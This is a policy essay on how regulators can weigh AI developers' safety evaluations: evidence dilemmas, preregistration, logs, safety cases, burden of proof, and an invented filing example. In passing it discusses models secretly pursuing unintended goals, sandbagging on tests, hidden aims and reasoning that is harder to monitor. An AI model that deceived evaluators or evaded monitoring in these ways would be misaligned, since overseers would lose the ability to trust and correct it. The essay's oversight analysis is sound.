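Irreversibility can be a reason to delay a rule or to adopt it early. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that environmental rules impose costs society cannot recover, which favours delay, while pollution can do permanent damage, which favours acting early. Similarly, an AI rule can lead companies to build test facilities or abandon products, and repealing the rule would not return the money. But a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that safeguards on models with published weights are easier to remove. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for caution both about an expensive licensing system and about publishing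 the weights of a potentially dangerous model.

One of Pindyck's models strongly supports delay. It assumes that a policy permanently ends emissions, that society can recover none of the cost, and that the damage from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time. Under these assumptions, society should wait until the damage is well above the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would recommend acting. The threshold is twice that level with a discount rate of 4%, no expected trend in the damage and a volatility of 20% a year.

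The result depends on the policy being permanent and its cost being unrecoverable. A legislature can repeal an AI rule, and companies then avoid any costs they have not yet paid. The model also assumes that damage changes gradually, so society can see it approaching the level that calls for action. A regulator might get no such warning before a catastrophe. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggests that the case for preserving flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, although it can fail. It does not establish whether the unrecoverable spending or the irreversible damage would be larger.

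### The evidence dilemma

Choosing between acting and waiting is harder with AI because the technology changes faster than the evidence about it. Bengio and colleagues, whose international review drew on more than 100 experts, call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench a rule that doesn't work or does harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprepared for a serious danger. The review does not recommend a policy.

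Bengio and colleagues point out that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. The delay therefore includes both the time the research takes and the time needed to turn its findings into law. If the longer delay meant that 60 of the harm occurred in the worked example instead of 30, waiting would result in a loss of 14 even with a perfect study.

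Protective measures can also take a long time to develop. The review's previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that waiting until the risk of people losing control of AI systems was clear might not leave enough time to solve the technical problems and build the capacity to govern such systems. This warning applied at least to a future in which AI progress was extremely fast and models commonly hid their aims.

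Google DeepMind has accepted part of this argument. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. But it also warns that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, and it puts off addressing some risks until more is known about the capabilities behind them. The company expects to be able to design better protections then, and argues that AI progress does not usually involve large sudden jumps.

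Waiting to address a risk is reasonable if there will be enough warning to act later. The company acknowledges that progress may accelerate, which would shorten the warning. Itself a developer, it does not regard waiting for proof as a safe default, though its position concerns its own safety measures and does not endorse any particular law.

### How an early rule can do harm

The strongest objection to acting early is that lawmakers may write a bad measurement into law. Suppose a legislature in 2024 had set safety duties according to a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI found badly flawed two years later. Developers would have had to keep reporting their scores until the legislature amended the law. A low score could have exempted a capable model, and companies would have had a reason to train their models for the test.

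A milder version of this problem already exists. The EU and California use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models face the heaviest duties. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now also improve a model's performance by using more computation when it answers questions, which a training threshold may not capture. Casper and colleagues concede that such thresholds are poor proxies for risk, but think they may be the only workable option until governments can evaluate models well themselves. This argument is stronger for a threshold that triggers reporting than for one that triggers a ban.

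Legislators can avoid writing a bad test into law by requiring a good evaluation without specifying the method. The EU Code does this by calling for "state of the art" methods, so the standard can improve without a new law. But Jackson and colleagues warn that without standard methods, regulators are left with qualitative descriptions and competing approaches. A developer can also defend almost any method when experts disagree about which is best. It would be better to let the regulator publish a list of acceptable methods and revise it as tests improve, if it has the staff.

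### Options between a full rule and no rule

Pindyck notes that governments rarely have to choose between adopting a policy now and never adopting it, and that they can begin with one of limited scope. A duty to produce evidence, such as incident reporting, is usually the cheapest place to start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers around the world agree on, supports this kind of reporting because it would greatly help research on the risks.

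In the worked example, suppose a reporting duty improved records enough to raise the study's detection rate from 50% to 90%. The expected cost of waiting would fall from 14 to 9.2, so the duty would be worth having if it cost less than 4.8. If the duty cost less than 0.8, waiting would again be better than adopting the full rule now. A company that sincerely wants more research before a costly rule therefore has a good reason to support a reporting duty.

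Some companies may worry that the information will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer to companies that say they want policy to follow the evidence, but policymakers can also misread evidence or use it selectively.

A government can also adopt a provisional rule and set a date to review it. Pindyck cites the economist Charles Kolstad, who found that temporary policies to cut emissions did better than permanent ones when people were still learning about the damage.

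Suppose the rule's cost of 10 is spread over time, with 3 falling during the study and 7 afterwards. A provisional rule prevents the early harm, and the regulator keeps it only if the study finds that the harm is real. With a perfect study, the expected cost is 3 plus 20% of 7, or 4.4, compared with 10 for acting permanently and 8 for waiting without a rule. With the weaker study, the regulator should keep the rule whatever the result, so the expected cost is 10, still below the 14 for waiting. But if companies must spend the whole 10 at the start, a provisional rule costs as much as a permanent one, and waiting for a perfect study is better.

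If a rule expires on its review date unless lawmakers renew it, a developer that dislikes the rule may benefit from producing no evidence. If the rule continues unless lawmakers repeal it, the developer has a reason to show that it is unnecessary, but a useless rule may survive because nobody gets around to removing it. The first problem seems worse when the developer controls most of the evidence.

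Another option is to agree in advance on a test result that will trigger a stricter rule. Many developers have adopted "if-then commitments" of this kind. For example, a developer might promise to add stronger security and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Writing a trigger into law would address the complaint that people who call for more research never specify what finding would be enough. It would also save time, because lawmakers would already have decided how to respond.

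Whether a trigger is met still depends on the test. Bengio and colleagues report that companies' commitments differ in their thresholds, testing frequency and margin for error. They also found no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

The law must also cover unclear results. If the stricter rule applies only once a test has shown the danger, a test that misses half of real dangers will leave half of them unregulated. If the rule applies unless the developer can rule the danger out, some harmless models will be restricted. In the worked example, a clean result from the weak study still left an expected harm of 11 against a cost of 10, so the second version would be better. It would be worse if the restrictions cost more than 11.

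### What developers do when they are unsure

Developers themselves often act before they have proof. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI likewise tightened security for GPT-6 Astra before it knew whether the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. It soon concluded that the model had, so waiting for certainty would have left a dangerous model less well protected.

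The 2025 precautions are harder to judge. Several addressed the risk that AI would help people make biological weapons, and the later laboratory trial with models from that summer was too small to show whether AI gives novices much help. The safeguards could still have been sensible for the same reason that the least burdensome rule in the table is worth adopting at once.

This record weakens any claim that a regulator needs proof of harm before acting. But a company's own precautions are easier to reverse than a law, and the company can fit them to a product it knows well. The company's conduct therefore supports requiring inexpensive safeguards more strongly than it supports a ban.

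Voluntary precautions are also easy to abandon. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had a serious reason, since a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. Bengio and colleagues describe the same competitive pressure across the industry.

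However, the change means the same test result could lead a company to pause in one year but not in another, depending on how far ahead it is. A regulator that postpones a rule because developers have promised to act on their own tests should therefore find out whether those promises depend on what competitors do. A law requiring every developer in a market to pause after a given test result would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing alone, but it would not bind companies that train and sell their models elsewhere.

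## How could a regulator weigh a developer's evaluation in practice?

How rigorous a test needs to be depends on how the regulator will use the result. A worrying result can justify imposing a duty on the developer even if the test was rough, but a reassuring result has to come from a much better test before it can excuse the developer from a duty.

The two possible mistakes do different amounts of harm. Suppose stricter safeguards do 1 unit of harm to society if a model doesn't need them, and leaving them off does 19 units if it does. The regulator should then require them whenever the chance that the model needs them is above 5%, because at 5% the expected harms are equal (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1). A rough test that raises the estimated chance from 3% to 8% is enough to justify the safeguards, even though the model is still probably harmless. If the estimate starts at 20%, the developer needs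 strong evidence to bring it below 5%.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar rule in *Declare and Justify* by considering what tests can show. They recommend running evaluations even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, because the results may still be informative, but they would not let a developer use such evaluations to argue that its model is safe.

If a bad result brings new duties and a good one brings little relief, a developer that would face no duties without testing may do better by not testing. A regulator can reduce this incentive by applying the stricter safeguards until the developer shows that its model doesn't need them. A bad result then usually adds no new duties, and a good one can release the developer from the safeguards. The EU Code's rule on outside assessment already works this way.

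This doesn't help a developer whose test uncovers a problem too serious for the default safeguards, because the developer may then face a delay or a ban. The regulator could give developers that report promptly some time to fix the problem, and reserve fines for concealment. It would still have to stop a seriously dangerous release, so developers would still have some reason not to test unless the law required it.

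### Making the reasoning visible

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind an evaluation and justify them to outside experts. They discuss three assumptions behind tests of an existing model: that the developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task, and that the testers brought out enough of the model's ability. They think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is human misuse. They don't see how developers could do so when the danger is an AI system acting on its own, which might find a route to harm that no person would think of.

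This tool is for checking the inference from "the model failed our test" to "the model is safe". Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would also halt development if the justification was inadequate. They say developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well. Their rule could therefore stop much of the work at leading companies. A regulator that finds this too drastic could use the same list but only refuse to relax a duty when the justification is inadequate.

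Officials also need enough detail to check the assumptions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a 28-item checklist for reports on tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. A developer that follows it states, among other things, which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, which safeguards were active, and how well human experts do on the same test. The checklist covers only the reporting, so a clear report of a bad test could satisfy every item.

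Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025 and found that coverage varied even within a report. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. No test in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met more than 5 of 19. None of the three reports included an example question, an omission that matters most for private tests. Anthropic described one set of 33 questions on biological weapons so briefly that readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

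An audit card adds details such as who ran the test, what access they had and who paid them. *Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each item. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what was tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. None explained what change would make its results out of date. The scoring also rewards candour about weaknesses, since a report could earn a 2 for admitting that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

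Both formats add paperwork. Reuel and colleagues try to reduce it with *Evaluation Cards*, which fill in much of the record automatically from public sources. For the median benchmark, those sources supplied only 10.7% of the documentation the system looks for. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* advises officials to read a blank as "not reported", never as a low score or as evidence of safety. The cards could be a quick first check on a published benchmark, but they can't cover tests that a developer keeps private.

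Some choices in a test are partly value judgements. When OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes, for example, it was deciding which kind of mistake would be worse. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Developers would record their decision at each point and the principles behind it, and the Office could see which companies differed from the rest. Her other examples include OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor.

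The list would expose these choices but leave developers free to make them. It is still only a proposal, and companies might fill it in with stock phrases. The Office could make stock answers harder to give by asking how the result would have changed under the opposite choice.

### Preventing selection and rehearsal

A developer can describe a test perfectly without disclosing that it picked the test from several versions. Registration makes such selection harder because the developer files the tasks, settings, scoring rule and pass mark before running the test, much as a drug company files the protocol for a trial. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". It also found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect of the harness on a model's safety.

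*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) is a working example of preregistration. The researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered their full protocol on 25 March 2026 and committed to testing future models from four companies. They later tested six, using the first, Grok 4.20, to confirm their findings and the other five to see whether the result persisted. They couldn't have tried the test on these models before registering it, because the models did not yet exist. A developer can try a test on its own unreleased model, so it would need to register the test early in training.

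*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because cost no longer discourages people from trying again until they like the result. This is a good answer to critics who argue that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. But cheap runs also make it easy to try an experiment in secret and register it afterwards.

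Registration might also discourage unexpected discoveries, although developers could still report them if they labelled them as unplanned. *Reproducibility* (2025), which recommends registration for AI research, acknowledges that registration can cause stress and lengthen projects, though researchers who have used it generally favour it. Reed and colleagues suggest a lighter version in which developers publish in advance which results would indicate a higher risk but remain free to revise their interpretation.

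Full logs would help a regulator catch undisclosed practice runs. A full log lists every run, including abandoned ones, with the model version, settings and transcript. The regulator could use it to count how many versions of a test the developer ran, or to rescore the answers with refusals left out. Since the developer keeps the log, the regulator needs protection against later editing. The developer could send it a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Fingerprints would not reveal runs that nobody logged, but the regulator could look for those in the developer's records of computing use.

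A developer can also train its model, deliberately or by accident, on questions like those in a registered test. To address this, a regulator can have the test rerun with questions the developer hasn't seen. If the model refuses every question in the original test but answers new ones of the same kind, the filed result was misleading.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains that evaluators have trouble keeping their questions secret when they test through a developer's servers. This was one reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" ARC-AGI puzzles, not the fully private ones. The AI Office can order a developer to stop recording the Office's tests, but most evaluators can't. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a developer could give evaluators one version of a model and customers another. They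 suggest giving each version an identifier, which would help only if someone could verify that it matched the model.

### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a written argument that states an objective, gives evidence that the system meets it, and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. The reader assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise, so a developer has to explain why good evaluation scores make the remaining risk acceptable.

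Britain introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways use them when deciding whether to grant a licence. They suit a field that changes quickly because developers can use whatever methods fit their systems, while a fixed rule may go out of date. But officials must judge each argument individually, which leaves more room for inconsistency and favouritism. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

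*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one trial of outside review. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do this, and that Gemini did not have both.

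The reviewers found that the company had not defined severe harm or explained whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They then challenged the claim about stealth. Faulty software has caused disasters without anyone needing to hide anything. In 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 bad code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

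Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion at which the reviewers' own definition of severe harm starts, which weakens the example. Both cases were also accidents, while Google DeepMind was writing about deliberate sabotage. But they show that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks, so a model might need less stealth than Google DeepMind assumed.

The reviewers found these gaps with very little help from the company, but only because it had published its argument. A developer that expects such criticism may publish less next time. A legal duty to file a safety case would remove that option, and confidential filing would make criticism less embarrassing.

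In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for AI tend to come too late. Aerospace engineers rely on careful decisions throughout an aircraft's design, not only on testing the finished product. An argument written just before release can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision the company has already made. Greenblatt, a critic the paper discusses, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. A regulator could encourage this by asking for a first version before training begins. It could then compare that version with the final one to see which claims the developer changed after seeing its results.

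### Who has to prove what?

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. At one extreme, developers would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with new medicines. Supporters argue that the possible harm is far greater than the benefit of an earlier release, and that developers have more staff and better information than any outside tester. Barnett and Thiergart would apply the same burden to continued development.

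At the other extreme, an authority would have to show that a model is dangerous before intervening. The best argument for this is that nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause serious harm. If the law demanded such proof, people could lose useful products because of a danger that doesn't exist. But the developer holds most of the evidence the authority would need, and the authority may get it only after the harm has happened.

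Buhl and colleagues describe an intermediate step in which developers must submit safety cases but the regulator can't block a release. Officials would gain experience, and lawmakers could give the regulator stronger powers if evidence of serious risk grew. In the EU, Code signatories must justify the risks they accept, and the Commission must justify a request to reduce a risk.

The amount of proof required matters as much as who has to provide it. Buhl and colleagues use the example of a safety case meant to show that a model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. Showing this from the model's record alone would take about 30 million years without such an event. A developer would instead have to rely on a detailed argument about how accidents happen. Nobody can yet make that argument convincingly for a general-purpose model, so a law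 that demanded this standard of proof would in effect ban such models.

It seems reasonable for a developer to bear the burden of proof when it wants to be exempt from an affordable safeguard, and for the authority to bear it when it wants to withdraw a product that people already use. The authority should need less proof if the developer has withheld the records that would settle the question.

### An invented filing

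The following example and its figures are invented. The law requires a new model to have tighter biology filters and stronger protection against theft of its weights, unless the developer shows that the model doesn't need them. The developer asks to be exempted from both requirements and reports that the model gave no dangerous answers to 300 biology prompts.

In the filing, the developer reports that its staff wrote 30 scenarios and worded each one ten ways. They gave each prompt once, without tools, to the version of the model meant for customers. The model refused 240 prompts and gave harmless answers to the other 60. A contractor paid by the developer checked the scoring and agreed with it. The developer doesn't say in the filing how many versions of the test it ran.

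| Aspect | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Weak | Only 30 different scenarios, and no pass mark set in advance |
| Elicitation | Very weak | One attempt, no tools, and refusals that may hide knowledge |
| Completeness | Unknown | No registration, log or count of versions |
| Independence | Partial | The contractor checked the scoring but did not choose the prompts |
| Relevance | Poor for this request | The test did not imitate skilled attackers or thieves, the people the stricter safeguards are meant to stop |

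The authority shouldn't average these grades, because even perfectly independent scoring would only confirm that the model refused most of the questions. If the developer had been required to state its assumptions, it would have had to write that a model that refuses a question can't answer it, and the fault would have been obvious.

The authority should refuse the request for now. The filing could still support a narrower claim, such as that the existing filters catch many plain requests. If the model had given three clearly dangerous answers, the authority could have acted on them despite the evaluation's weak design.

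Some additional evidence would improve the grades without changing the decision. A log might prove that the developer ran only one version of the test, and a second contractor might confirm the scores, but neither would show what information the model has learned.

A better test would use a version of the model trained not to refuse, with tools and ten attempts at each task. The authority's experts would write 300 separate scenarios that the developer hasn't seen. Before the test, the authority and the developer would register that the model counts as having a dangerous ability if it gives useful help in more than 15 scenarios.

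Suppose the model gives useful help in four scenarios, and extra attempts and better prompts no longer raise that number. If the logs are complete and there is no sign of sandbagging, the authority could grant the exemption. The exemption should end when the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools.

Now suppose the model helps in 120 scenarios. It clearly has the knowledge, so the developer can only argue that its current filters are good enough. The developer could invite skilled attackers to spend several weeks trying to get past them. If the attackers failed, the authority might drop its demand for tighter filters, but it should still require protection against theft because a thief could run the model without filters.

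The hardest result to judge would be 14 scenarios, with the number still rising as the model gets more attempts. The model would be below the threshold, but the testers wouldn't have found its limit. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the safeguards should stay until the developer has tested further. A laboratory trial with novices might also help settle the question.

### What would these checks cost?

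The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. If ten developers each released three major models a year, reviewing one such safety case per model would take 120 person-months a year, or ten full-time reviewers. Reviewing a separate case for each of five kinds of risk would take 50 reviewers, almost a third of the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommended for the AI Office's work on general-purpose models. Rerunning evaluations would also require engineers and computing power. An authority can avoid much of this work by giving ordinary filings a short check and reserving full reviews for requests to relax a safeguard.

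Confidential filing protects developers' trade secrets and evaluators' questions, but it also prevents the public from seeing whether officials have been too lenient. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could explain individual decisions or submit to audits themselves.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend having a third party privately check details that would be dangerous to publish, as Reed and colleagues suggested for elicitation methods. Even a confidential archive is risky, because one theft could expose every company's most dangerous prompts and answers. The authority could instead inspect the worst material at the developer's offices and keep only a cryptographic hash of each file.

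Small developers would find all this hardest to afford. If a reviewer costs $15,000 a month, four person-months cost $60,000, which is 0.06% of a $100 million training budget but 3% of a $2 million one. *Audit Cards* acknowledges that thorough reporting may be especially difficult for small organisations. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to affect few small developers, because building the most capable models is so expensive.

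Standard templates would reduce the cost, and a company that builds on another developer's model could reuse that developer's filing and test only what it has added. Exempting all small companies would be riskier, since a cheap, specialised biology model might be more dangerous than a large general one. The authority could instead start with a short screening test of a small developer's model and pay for the full evaluation itself if the results were concerning.
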